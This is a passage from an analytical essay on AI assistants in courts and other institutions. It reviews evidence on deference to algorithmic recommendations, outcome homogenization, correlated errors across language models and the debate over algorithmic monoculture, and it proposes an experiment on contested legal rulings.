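Albright found a similar racial pattern in Kentucky, where a 2011 law required judges to consider risk scores when setting bail. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), judges overrode the lenient default more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same moderate risk rating. Albright's later paper, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated the effect of the recommendation from that of the score and found that a lenient recommendation made judges more lenient even when the risk was about the same. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects the judge from blame if a released defendant commits a violent crime.

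Fear of blame can narrow a judge's choice without either of the effects Schwartz describes. Brandt could know that the law lets her refuse, think that refusing is the better ruling, and still sign because agreeing with the tool is safer than explaining why she disagreed.

Imai and colleagues ran the first randomised trial of a risk score in a working court, in Dane County, Wisconsin. Across 1,891 cases, they randomly varied whether the judge saw the score, which came with a recommendation about bail. Judges who saw it followed the recommendation 70% of the time, but they made no fewer mistakes about who would reoffend than judges who didn't. The 70% figure doesn't measure the recommendation's influence, because judges who never saw it would often have made the same decision. The same difficulty applies to the council officer who agreed with the software 500 times.

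The judges in that court were probably right to depart from the tool. A later analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the algorithm alone would have been harsher and less accurate than the judges. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, who studied 62 bail judges elsewhere, found that some outperformed their algorithm when they overrode it. Those judges paid more attention to violence and aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, a weak predictor of misconduct on release.

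Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had modest effects at most, and that the available evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance. This is the best evidence against Schwartz's concern, since it comes from real judges deciding real cases. But a risk score is a number or a category, usually without an argument attached. An AI assistant can also summarise the file, put the considerations in order and draft the reasons that the judge will sign. Judges may find a well-written draft harder to ignore than a score.

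### When the experts can't agree on the answer

Nearly all of these studies measure whether people accept wrong advice. That requires an answer key, such as the solution to a puzzle or a record of who was rearrested, so researchers naturally prefer questions that have one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi chose to review risk scores partly because it is much harder to measure whether a legal opinion is correct. But a study scored against an answer key counts it as a success whenever someone adopts the correct answer, and has no category for a person who gave up one defensible answer for another.

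In Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, 51 Hungarian high-school students looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once alone and once with a deliberately imperfect AI. In the AI round, they recorded their own answer before seeing the AI's. The AI raised their accuracy, measured against the public dataset's labels, from 60.4% to 65.3%.

A radiologist and two trainees then graded the images independently and decided that 23 of the 50 were too unclear to call. When the students' answers on the other 27 were scored against this panel's labels, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could easily have been chance. Most of the apparent benefit had come from the unclear images. After seeing the AI's answers for these, the students switched to the dataset's label 116 times and away from it 26 times. In all, they changed 12% of their answers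 on the unclear images, compared with 7% on the clear ones.

The students changed their answers most often where the experts couldn't say which answer was right, and the original scoring counted this as an improvement. But the students had no medical training, and the panel's members often disagreed with one another. An unclear X-ray also differs somewhat from a contested case, because the knee either has arthritis or doesn't, whereas on Hart's view there may be nothing further to discover about a late filing.

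### An experiment on contested cases

To measure flattening directly, researchers would need cases in which both answers are defensible, and would need to recommend each answer to different judges. They could start with late-filing disputes and have experienced appeals judges confirm that they would uphold either ruling. A separate group of trial judges would decide the same disputes without AI. The researchers would keep only the disputes that still divided this group after everyone had the same facts and had corrected any plain errors.

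New judges would then decide the files after reading one of two drafts, assigned at random. One draft excuses the delay and the other refuses to, and both are accurate and equally well written. The effect of the recommendation is

pull = Pr(excuse | draft excuses) − Pr(excuse | draft refuses)

Suppose 60% of judges excuse the delay without AI, 80% excuse it after reading the first draft, and 45% excuse it after reading the second. The pull is the difference between the last two rates, 35 percentage points, so at least 35% of the judges would have ruled whichever way their draft did. An answer key could not detect a mistake by any of these judges.

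Even if a recommendation had a large effect on judges' rulings, that wouldn't prove flattening, because a judge who changes her mind after reading a good argument has used her judgment. The researchers could test whether the arguments explain the effect by giving some judges the full arguments for both rulings, in identical words, and changing only the recommendation at the end. Any effect that remained could not come from the arguments.

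A further comparison would help tell the two levels of flattening apart. Before the judges read the draft, the researchers would tell a random half of them that the law permits both rulings. If the draft's pull disappeared in that half, the other judges had probably failed to see the choice. If the pull remained, they had seen the choice and the draft had still moved them, through anchoring or fear of blame. The researchers would then ask the judges what share of their colleagues would have ruled the other way, to find out whether the draft had made disagreement seem rarer than it is.

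Finally, a study could test Schwartz's reply to the sceptic by telling some judges that a draft was written by a clerk and others that the same draft was written by an AI. If the draft influenced both groups equally, her concern would apply just as much to clerks' drafts, which courts have accepted for generations.

The experiment would be feasible. If the true pull were 15 points, a study of about 350 rulings would have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a 15-point difference between the pull of the AI's draft and the clerk's would take about 1,400 rulings. A real study would need somewhat more, because both figures assume independent rulings and several rulings by the same judge aren't fully independent. Partridge and Eldridge's sentencing study was about as large.

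Judges making mock rulings might defer more than usual because nothing is at stake, or less because they know that researchers are watching. The Los Angeles court could reduce the first problem by using real files, since it says that it is already testing its tool on motions that judges have decided. Other judges could reconsider those motions with one draft or the other, without any risk to the parties. The researchers should also include some files with only one permitted ruling and give a few judges a draft with that ruling. A useful assistant should strongly influence decisions on those files and have much less influence on the contested ones.

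## Outcome homogenization and how much has been measured

That experiment would measure how much a draft influences one judge. If every judge in the county reads drafts from the same model, the drafts influence them all in the same direction. A litigant may never notice, because one judge normally decides each case. The effect is easier to see where people can try again elsewhere. An applicant rejected by one employer or charity can go to another, which may accept them if the rules left the choice open.

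Outcome homogenization means that people get the same result from every decision-maker more often than they would if the decisions were independent. Researchers mostly study refusals, because a first acceptance is usually worth far more to a person than a second. They call it systemic exclusion when everyone a person applies to turns them down.

### Measuring shared refusals

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a simple measure. They divide the share of people who fail everywhere by the share who would fail everywhere if the decisions were independent:

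*H* = Pr(all *k* decision-makers refuse the same person) / (*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₖ)

Here *f*₁ is the share of people that decision-maker 1 refuses, and so on. *H* is 1 if the refusals overlap only as much as chance predicts, and higher if they fall on the same people more often than that. A "refusal" can be a wrong decision, if there is an answer key, or an unfavourable one, so the measure also works for contested cases.

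Suppose 1,000 people in hardship each apply to three charities, which refuse 20%, 30% and 50% of them. If the decisions are independent, all three refuse 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 3% of the applicants, or 30 people. If 90 people get nothing, *H* is 90/30 = 3. Now suppose the charities buy the same scoring software and differ only in where they set the cutoff. Everyone who fails at the most generous charity then also fails at the other two, so 200 people get nothing and *H* is 6.7, even though each charity refuses the same share of applicants as before.

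But a high ratio doesn't prove that the charities share anything. Suppose half of the applicants have strong claims that no charity refuses. The other half have weak claims, and the three charities independently refuse 40%, 60% and 100% of those. The overall refusal rates are still 20%, 30% and 50%, but all three charities now refuse 120 people (500 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 1), and *H* is 4. Human decision-makers who never talk to each other will produce a ratio above 1 whenever some cases are weaker than others. To measure the effect of a shared assistant, we would need the ratio both with and without it.

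The ratio also has an upper limit. If three employers each reject 90% of applicants using one shared ranking, they will all reject the same 90%, but *H* will be only 0.9/0.729, or about 1.2. The share of people who fail everywhere is therefore worth looking at as well.

### Early tests

Bommasani and colleagues used the measure to test whether more people fail everywhere when decision-makers' systems share parts, such as training data or an underlying model. They called this the component-sharing hypothesis. They trained simple models on credit and census records, giving the models either the same records or different records from the same source. Error rates were nearly identical, but the models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often. The overlap was greater for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that only compares groups could miss it.

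The results on text mostly supported the hypothesis that sharing an underlying model makes outcomes more alike. On photographs of celebrities, however, models built on a shared foundation overlapped less than models trained from scratch, contrary to the researchers' prediction. They suspected that the models trained from scratch had all learned the quirks of one narrow dataset. These experiments only loosely resemble a court where every judge uses the same assistant, because each model had a different task, such as predicting employment or health insurance.

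Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, studied commercial products instead. They used records from 2020 to 2022 of services from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, covering eleven datasets and three services for each task. In every dataset, all three services failed on the same item more often than chance would predict. On one set of spoken commands, the services had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7% of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%, which makes *H* about 4.9.

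Better products didn't help much with these shared failures. When one service improved, items that both of its competitors got wrong made up 27% of the mistakes it could have fixed, but only about 10% of the mistakes it did fix. Some of these items may have been harder, though Toups and colleagues had no difficulty labelling the examples they looked at.

They also compared AI models with board-certified dermatologists on images of skin conditions, and the dermatologists' results were more homogeneous. So we can't assume that AI models produce more homogeneous results than human experts. But the models' results were more homogeneous on images of darker skin than on images of lighter skin, a problem the dermatologists' results didn't have.

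### Different models with the same mistakes

Using models from several developers, as Learned Hand does, may reduce homogenization less than a court might hope, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one covering 349 language models and the other 71. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In the smaller collection, each question had three wrong answers, so random wrong guesses would match a third of the time, but the models matched 60% of the time. In the larger collection, where most questions had ten options, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guesses.

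Models from the same company overlapped more in their mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If that trend has continued, today's leading models may share more of their mistakes than the models in the study did.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two students who both miss a question will often choose the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues didn't compare the models with people, and their questions had right answers. On medical dilemmas with no right answer, the ValuePrism study found that models differed from one another about as much as physicians did.

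The hiring simulation is closer to a decision that people could defend either way. Kim and colleagues had 20 models score 60 real résumés against job descriptions. They then imagined firms advertising the same job, each interviewing its top-scoring quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random instead, only 0.75²⁰ of applicants, about 0.3%, would get no interview. When the 20 firms used different models, about 20% got none. If all the firms used one model, they would interview the same people, and the other 75% would get no interview.

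Using many models therefore helped a great deal, but their decisions were still far from independent. Five or six firms choosing at random would shut out about as many people as the 20 models did. Some of the people the models shut out may have been unsuited to the job, in which case human recruiters would have rejected them too. The simulation can't show how many, because it didn't include human recruiters for comparison.

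A second simulation modeled hiring instead of interviews. Each of 30 firms hired one of the 60 applicants, so 30 people found work whichever models the firms used, but homogenization changed who was hired and by which firm. With a single model, successful applicants ended up at firms they liked better, because several firms wanted them and they could choose. Sending 30 applications instead of one only doubled a person's chance of a job when every firm used the same model, but raised it about sevenfold when firms chose at random.

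Models may also converge when they write. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers compared time to a river, and the team concluded that different models produce strikingly similar text. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute how much the experiment proves. The original study compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which are bound to look different. Schaeffer and colleagues instead examined pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, and 20–32% of them counted as similar by the original standard. Some convergence remained under this stricter test, and newer models still used a river in 80.5% of their time metaphors. But neither team asked a matching group of people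 for metaphors, and people might well have chosen the river too.

### Who gets shut out

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) asked in *Monocultural Biases* which applicants are most likely to be rejected everywhere. They gave ten language models a job advertisement and two invented candidates, and had each model choose one to call back. They built the candidates from real data on 76 occupations. For each pair, they kept one candidate's qualifications fixed and changed the name and graduation year to suggest a different race, gender or age. Each model judged each version 20 times.

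A candidate counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more than half the time. If each model rejected half of the candidates, about 1% would be excluded if the models decided independently and about 50% if they all agreed.

Bone and colleagues tested each model before and after post-training, the stage in which developers shape a model's replies. Post-training raised the exclusion rate from 5.6% to 17.3%. Most of the increase came from growing agreement about qualifications. The models had become better at matching candidates to the job, so they more often selected the same person.

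The models also came to share a bias against older applicants. After post-training, they excluded 20.1% of candidates who appeared to be over 45 and 14.5% of equally qualified candidates who appeared to be under 35. Post-training worsened the treatment of older candidates in eight of the ten models. There was no such consistent shift by race or gender, and the models tended to favour Black and female candidates slightly.

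An older applicant who meets one prejudiced recruiter can try another firm. Bommasani and colleagues cite an experiment on large American employers in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions, so where a person applied mattered a lot. If ten models are all biased against older applicants, applying elsewhere helps less.

However, the 17.3% is based only on single comparisons, in which nine or ten models rejected a candidate for one vacancy in favor of one rival. Nobody measured whether the same person would also lose the next vacancy to someone else. The models read short lists of job titles, degrees and skills instead of full résumés. All ten were open-weight models small enough to run on a single chip, and employers may use larger ones. As in Kim's simulation, there were no human recruiters, so we don't know what share of these candidates ten human recruiters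 would have rejected.

### One vendor and thousands of employers

*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal lawsuit in California, may eventually provide evidence from real hiring. Workday sells recruitment software. According to Fennemore's *A New Storm for Employers May Be Forming in the California Sunshine*, the lead plaintiff says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and was rejected every time. He argues that the software takes part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than only applying each employer's criteria.

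In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed other applicants over 40 to join his age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have joined. The court has since also let claims under California law proceed, Law360 reported in *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes of applicants who allege discrimination by race, sex, age or disability.

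On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to refuse those classes and to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027, and the court hasn't yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

Workday argues, in part, that there is no monoculture. More than 11,500 organisations use its software, but each decides whether to switch on the disputed features and how to set them up, and its own recruiters decide whom to reject. Two companies built those features, using different data. These are good points. A score can't homogenize decisions at firms that never see it, and firms that weigh it differently will reject different people. But Kim and colleagues' results suggest that separate development alone doesn't guarantee different rankings.

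Another of Workday's arguments is weaker. It relies on the plaintiffs' statements, which describe the same outcome, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that hadn't. This is poor evidence that the features made no difference, because people who got the job had little reason to join the lawsuit. We would expect to read about rejections from both groups of employers even if the features mattered a great deal. A proper comparison would include everyone who applied.

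The plaintiff's 100 rejections don't settle the question either. If every employer independently rejects 95% of its applicants, a typical applicant has a 0.6% chance of being rejected 100 times in a row. At a rejection rate of 99%, the chance is 37%. Among millions of applicants, many would have such a record even without shared software.

To calculate *H*, the plaintiffs would need to follow the same people across many employers and compare the employers that used a score with those that didn't. Even then, they might not be able to detect a bias against older workers, because Workday says the data they obtained doesn't include applicants' ages.

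### People who share an assistant

In the simulations, models decide alone. A judge or doctor can ignore an assistant, so a consistent model may not make the people it advises decide more alike. To test whether it does, researchers can give the same cases to a group of professionals with and without a shared assistant, and measure how much their answers vary. Few studies have done this, and they come mostly from medicine.

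In one of them, *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, pathologists graded samples for precancerous changes and cancer, with and without an AI tool. The tool raised average agreement between pairs of pathologists from 0.616 to 0.736, where 1 is perfect agreement. Pathologists with the tool also matched the reference diagnoses better than the AI did alone, so they weren't just copying it. The readers in the iSight study, who recorded their own answers first, converged much less.

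An assistant can also make people's decisions less alike. *AI-Based EMG Reporting* describes a trial in which physicians wrote reports on electrical tests of nerves and muscles. Agreement was 0.74–0.76 among physicians working alone and 0.67–0.69 among those with an AI tool. The AI's own reports scored only 0.32–0.33. The tool was probably inconsistent and passed some of that inconsistency on to the physicians. A shared assistant can homogenize decisions only if it gives everyone similar advice.

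Greater accuracy can produce agreement by itself. In a study of stroke treatment, *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, AI support raised the share of correct decisions by non-specialists from 60% to 85%, while experts gained little. The study didn't measure agreement, but if each decision had two options and the doctors' mistakes were independent, that improvement alone would raise the rate at which two non-specialists agree from 52% to about 74%. Few people would object to this kind of convergence. In a contested case, at least on Hart's view, more agreement can't result from fewer mistakes.

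There doesn't appear to be a comparable study of judges. The Pakistani trial gave hundreds of judges the same assistant, but it didn't test whether two judges using it would rule the same way on the same case.

The late-filing experiment could fill this gap by adding a group of judges who all read whichever draft the court's real assistant produces. On the experiment's invented figures, two randomly chosen judges agree 52% of the time without AI (0.6² + 0.4²). If every judge reads the draft that excuses the delay, 80% excuse it and two judges agree 68% of the time. If each judge instead gets one of the two drafts at random, 62.5% excuse the delay (the average of 80% and 45%) and two judges agree only 53% of the time. The drafts influence individual judges just as strongly in both arrangements, but only the shared draft makes their rulings noticeably more alike.

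## Whether shared decisions are worse than scattered ones

Defenders of consistency will be pleased if one assistant leads all the judges on a court to rule alike. Critics of algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models that share components, mostly argue that it shuts the same people out everywhere, wastes information, or keeps institutions from learning.

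The fullest reply to critics of monoculture is Hedden and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), which concludes that monoculture is less of a problem than they suppose. Raghavan had earlier helped prove the best-known theorem against it. The paper is mainly about hiring and leaves medicine and criminal justice to future work, so some of its replies need adapting before they apply to a court.

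### Shutting out the same people

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, give the argument from exclusion roughly as follows:

1. An employer who rejects a qualified applicant for a silly reason, such as her shoelaces, doesn't usually wrong her. Apart from discrimination and broken promises, nobody has a right that private employers or lenders choose sensibly.
2. Screening algorithms have silly criteria too, because they pick up accidental patterns in their training data. If the few graduates of one college in the data happened to be bad employees, an algorithm may mark down everyone from that college.
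3. When many employers use the same algorithm, or algorithms trained on the same data, the same applicant fails everywhere.
4. Losing access to most jobs or loans does serious damage to a person's life, so it needs a justification.
5. A silly criterion can't provide one. Even a sensible criterion may not, if all it does is help employers to meet their own aims.
6. The remedy is to stop the mistakes from falling on the same people everywhere. Finding and removing every silly criterion would be much harder.

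Creel and Hellman exempt criminal justice from step 1 because the stakes there create a duty to be accurate. If a judge jails a defendant for a silly reason, the defendant has a complaint even if no other judge would make the same mistake.

In the abstract of her talk *Ethics of Algorithmic Monoculture and Systemic Exclusion*, Creel (2025) asks whether such exclusion is unfair even when it has nothing to do with bias. According to Hedden and Raghavan, her answer relies on contractualism, the theory that an arrangement is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject it. On this account, people whom every employer shuts out could reasonably reject monoculture, provided that some cheap and workable alternative would reduce exclusion instead of moving it to other people.

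Hedden and Raghavan doubt that polyculture, where decision-makers use different algorithms, would meet this condition. Suppose that two firms each hire one of three candidates, A, B and C, and Firm 1 chooses first. If the firms share an algorithm, it can rank the candidates in six ways, and C misses out in the two that put C last, or one-third. If each firm has its own algorithm, there are 36 possible pairs of rankings. C misses out when Firm 1 puts A or B first (four of its six rankings) and Firm 2 prefers the other one to C (three of its six). That makes 12 of the 36 pairs, again one-third. With separate algorithms, C can miss out even if neither firm ranks C last. One person goes without a job either way. Similarly, 30 people found work in Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation however many models the firms used.

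Hedden and Raghavan reject the objection that monoculture will leave the same person jobless every year. They argue that any decent algorithm takes account of new qualifications and recent work, so its rankings will change. Separate algorithms can also reject the same person repeatedly. Suppose two firms each have one job, and one ranks the candidates A, B, C while the other ranks them C, B, A. B gets neither job, and if both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B is rejected again.

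This answer works better for things that people can change, such as their training, than for things they can't, such as their age. Bone and colleagues found that ten models shared a bias against older applicants. Counting jobs also leaves out the variety of people who can get them. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a society where every good thing goes to warriors, who are selected by a single test. The number of warriors is fixed, but a single test rewards only the talents it measures and magnifies any flaw in how it measures them. Several tests would let different kinds of people become warriors, even if the same number failed.

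### Fixed places and fixed thresholds

Hedden and Raghavan concede that their reply fails if firms hire everyone who scores above a fixed threshold. A candidate is then more likely to clear it somewhere if the firms use different algorithms. They think this is unrealistic for hiring, because it assumes that different algorithms would create more jobs. But many public decisions do work this way, since a judge who grants one person bail doesn't have to refuse someone else.

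| Decision | Is the number of favourable decisions fixed? | Can a person try again after a refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care bed | Yes, by the number of beds | Perhaps at another hospital |
| Hardship grant | Yes, if the budget is capped | Often, at another charity |
| Bail | No | Sometimes, at a later hearing |
| Asylum | Usually not | Mainly on appeal |
| Exam pass | No, unless the examiners set a quota | Usually, by resitting |

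When applicants must meet a threshold and have only one chance, a shared assistant doesn't make refusals more common on average, but it makes the total much less predictable. Suppose that 1,000 asylum seekers have similar borderline cases and that each judge would refuse half of them. Judges who decide independently will almost certainly refuse between 450 and 550. An assistant that treats all 1,000 alike will lead the judges to refuse everyone or no one. Until people know which way the assistant leans, the expected number of refusals is 500 either way. A policy of refusing all 1,000 would be easier to notice and challenge than 500 scattered refusals, but nobody in the group would get asylum until a challenge succeeded.

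Where people can try again, shared decisions also increase the number who never succeed, as happened when three charities bought the same scoring software. The argument from exclusion is therefore strongest for decisions with a threshold and several chances, such as applications to charities without a fixed budget. It is weak for the builder with the late brief, because only one judge rules on it. His main second chance is an appeal, and whether a shared assistant reduces that chance depends on how much information the second court adds.

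### A better algorithm and worse hires

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that firms can be worse off when they all use the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than any firm's own recruiters. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in a random order. Each firm can use its own recruiters' ranking, which is independent of the other firm's, or a shared algorithm. Under fairly mild conditions, for recruiters of any given accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does better by using, whatever the other firm does. But when both firms use it, the people they hire are worse in total than if both had kept their recruiters.

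An example shows how this can happen. Three candidates are worth 200, 100 and 0 points to either firm. Recruiters rank the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. In a standard model of imperfect rankings, each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor (0.5 for the recruiters and 0.46 for the algorithm). The average results are:

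| Rankings used | Points for each firm |
|---|---|
| Both use their own recruiters | 124.1 |
| Only one uses the algorithm | 127.7 for that firm, 122.9 for the other |
| Both use the algorithm | 123.6 |

Each firm gains by switching to the algorithm, but once both have switched, both are slightly worse off than at the start. The loss comes from the second hire. If a mistake in the shared ranking leads the first firm to hire the wrong person, the second firm has to choose from the same faulty ranking. A fresh ranking would give it a new chance to spot somebody good. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee filling two posts. Under their conditions, the committee does better to rank the remaining candidates afresh the next day than to hire its original runner-up.

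The loss in this example is under half a percent, and it disappears if the algorithm ranks the best candidate first 61% of the time. Hedden and Raghavan describe the gap in the original model as modest. They also point out that recruiters' mistakes aren't independent, since recruiters tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate people with foreign accents. A firm that notices good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks can hire them, so competition should limit the damage.

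Competition doesn't protect courts in this way, because a judge who notices a good argument that the assistant missed doesn't win business from other judges. But the theorem doesn't apply directly to courts either, because it depends on two firms choosing from one pool, and Judge Alvarez and Judge Brandt decide separate cases. If an assistant is more accurate than both judges on questions with right answers, both should get more of those questions right by following it. Independence matters when several people judge the same case, as on appeal panels or when a patient asks for a second opinion.

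### How many opinions a panel contains

Suppose that *n* judges average their estimates, that each judge's error has variance σ², and that any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error is

(σ² / *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

If *m* judges made independent errors, it would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judges:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

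With a correlation of 0.5, 20 judges count as 20/10.5, or about 1.9. Adding more judges can never raise the number above 1/ρ, which is 2 in this case. (The nine examiners with a correlation of 0.25 in the earlier example about exam marks count as three.)

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for AI models. *RoPoLL* (2026), a study of AI models that grade other models' answers, found average correlations of 0.49 on two datasets and 0.71 on a third. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The most common answer among 100 people counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine models agreed,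 they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent.

People's answers were less correlated. By a rougher estimate, ten people counted as between 4.0 and 5.8 independent people across three sets of questions. The nine models are not the latest, however. Departing from the majority also isn't necessarily an error when people disagree about a question, but the models still counted as only 2.67 independent models on questions where at least 80% of people agreed.

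A panel of AI judges can still be useful when their errors are correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026) tested 21 judges on product data for online shops. They were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, but the panel still outperformed every individual judge. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Kohli found a much smaller difference between same-family and different-family pairs, and the most correlated pair in that study was Claude and Gemini, which come from different companies.

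Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used similar questions and got about two effective votes from 32 models. They also measured how closely the models' votes matched the way people's answers divided, which matters more for contested cases. The 32 models matched that division about as well as two to four randomly chosen people would. If the same holds for legal questions, a judge who wants to know how colleagues would divide on a late filing could learn about as much by asking three of them as by asking 32 models.

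### Appeals

An appeal is a second opinion on a case that one court has already decided. Suppose that the trial court and the appeals court each reach the wrong answer 10% of the time, and that whenever they disagree, further argument brings out the right answer. Only the cases that both courts get wrong then stay wrong. If each court's error rate is *p* and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of such cases is

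*p*² + ρ × *p*(1 − *p*)

Suppose a trial court and an appeals court each get 10% of cases wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases, and the appeals court catches nine out of ten of the trial court's errors. If both rely on the same assistant and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong in 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09, or 6.4%, of cases, and the appeals court catches only about a third of the trial court's errors.

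The assumption about disagreements matters because, if the appeals court simply replaced every ruling with its own, it would overturn as many correct rulings as wrong ones, and 10% of cases would end up wrong at any correlation. Independent errors help because they produce more disagreements, which show which cases need a closer look. The courts disagree in 18% of cases if their errors are independent, but in only 7.2% if the correlation is 0.6. Human courts aren't fully independent either, since appeals judges read the trial judge's reasons and had a similar education, so a shared assistant does harm to the extent that it raises a correlation that already exists.

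Buying a separately trained model for the appeals court may not lower the correlation much. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, studied the chance that several models all fail on the same person when developers have only one dataset to train them on. Retraining with fresh randomness can help if the original mistake depended on chance events during training, but not if the data contain no cases like that person's. If one late filing in 1,000 involves a particular excuse, a random set of 1,000 late filings has a 37% chance of containing no example of it, in which case every model trained on that set may mishandle the excuse. With 5,000 filings, the chance of having no example is under 1%.

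These figures cover plain errors. In a contested case, an appeals court has no mistake to catch, but a shared assistant could still do some harm. Appeals judges who had read its memo might find the trial ruling so obviously right that they never discussed the alternative.

### What courts learn from disagreement

American lawyers say that a legal question "percolates" when several lower courts work on it before the Supreme Court settles it. In a 1995 dissent, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that a period of diverse opinions in the lower courts can lead to a better-informed and more lasting final ruling. The late requests for a jury trial are a small example, because appeals courts worked out two sensible conditions only after years of varied rulings. *Resisting the Echo Chamber*, a column in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, warns that AI could make judgments more alike. The drawback of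 percolation is that people with the same claim win in one region and lose in another until the question is settled.

Computer scientists study a similar problem as the trade-off between exploiting and exploring. Exploiting means choosing the option that looks best so far, and exploring means trying a less certain one that may be better. If the better option gets poor results early on, people who always exploit will drop it and never find out they were wrong.

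Hedden and Raghavan themselves developed what they consider perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. In their model, people choose one after another between two options with unknown success rates, and each picks the option with the better record so far. Under monoculture, everyone sees all the earlier results, while under polyculture, separate groups see only their own results, apart from a few initial ones that everybody shares. Over a long enough period, monoculture is more likely to misidentify the better option. If each group independently had a 20% chance of dropping the better option too soon, five groups would all drop it only 0.03% of the time.

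They describe several ways to avoid the problem. A shared algorithm can explore deliberately, as Google and Netflix do when they sometimes show results they expect to be slightly worse. A few people who ignore its recommendations may also be enough. In hiring, firms can't all hire the same favourite candidate, so some have to try less obvious ones. But in their hiring simulations, polyculture still learned better than an ordinary monoculture.

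In bail decisions, courts could lose the evidence they need to correct a mistaken risk estimate. A judge has to release a defendant to find out whether he would return to court. In the earlier example, Alvarez would release anyone with an estimated risk below 50%, and Brandt would release only those below 20%. If the assistant's estimate of 30% for some group is too high, the outcomes for the defendants Alvarez releases will show the mistake. If every judge adopts Brandt's threshold, nobody releases these defendants and the estimate goes uncorrected. Those outcomes wouldn't show which threshold is right, however, because that depends on how much weight the law should give to liberty.

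The comparison fits less well for a question like what counts as good cause. Courts learn about such questions mainly from one another's reasons, and no later event proves that Alvarez was right to excuse the builder. An assistant could put the best arguments for both rulings in one memo, and judges would see more of the arguments than they do now. But if they all followed its recommendation, lawyers and higher courts would never see the other ruling applied to real cases, including the unusual ones where it causes trouble.

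### Combining models or spreading them out

Hedden and Raghavan's preferred remedy for lost information is an ensemble, which combines many algorithms into one. They simulated firms hiring from 1,000 candidates. A shared ranking based on the average of all the firms' estimates produced the best hires. Separate rankings did almost as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worse than both. They accept that an ensemble may not be feasible, because combining human opinions would require asking every hiring manager about every candidate. Their simulation also treated the firms' errors as independent, which makes averaging work better than it would with real models.

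In contested cases, an ensemble that recommends one ruling has the same drawback as a single model. It takes more information into account, but every judge still gets the same recommendation. Publishing its members' votes would help only if they split much as judges do, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that they might not.

A court could instead give different models to different judges. Li and colleagues found that replacing one or two members of a small panel of models raised its diversity, by their measure, by 25–56% and made it slightly more accurate. The new members were individually weaker than the ones they replaced, but they made different mistakes. A court that picks the three highest-scoring models may therefore get much the same opinion from all three.

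Having judges on the same court use different models also brings back the complaint about judges, because the builder's case would depend on which company's software his judge happened to use. A judge who had merely signed the draft couldn't explain why that should matter. It might be better for trial judges to share one assistant and for appeals judges to use a very different one, or none. Trial rulings would stay consistent, and appeals would keep more of their value as a check.

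### Drawing lots

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue for deliberately using chance to allocate scarce goods. They start from philosopher John Broome's view that when there isn't enough of a good for everyone with a claim to it, fairness gives each of them some chance of getting it, and a better chance to those with stronger claims. Suppose one patient has a 51% chance of surviving with a donated kidney and another has 49%. The usual method would always give the kidney to the first patient. A lottery weighted by those figures would give the second a 49% chance of receiving it and lower the expected survival rate by only about one percentage point.

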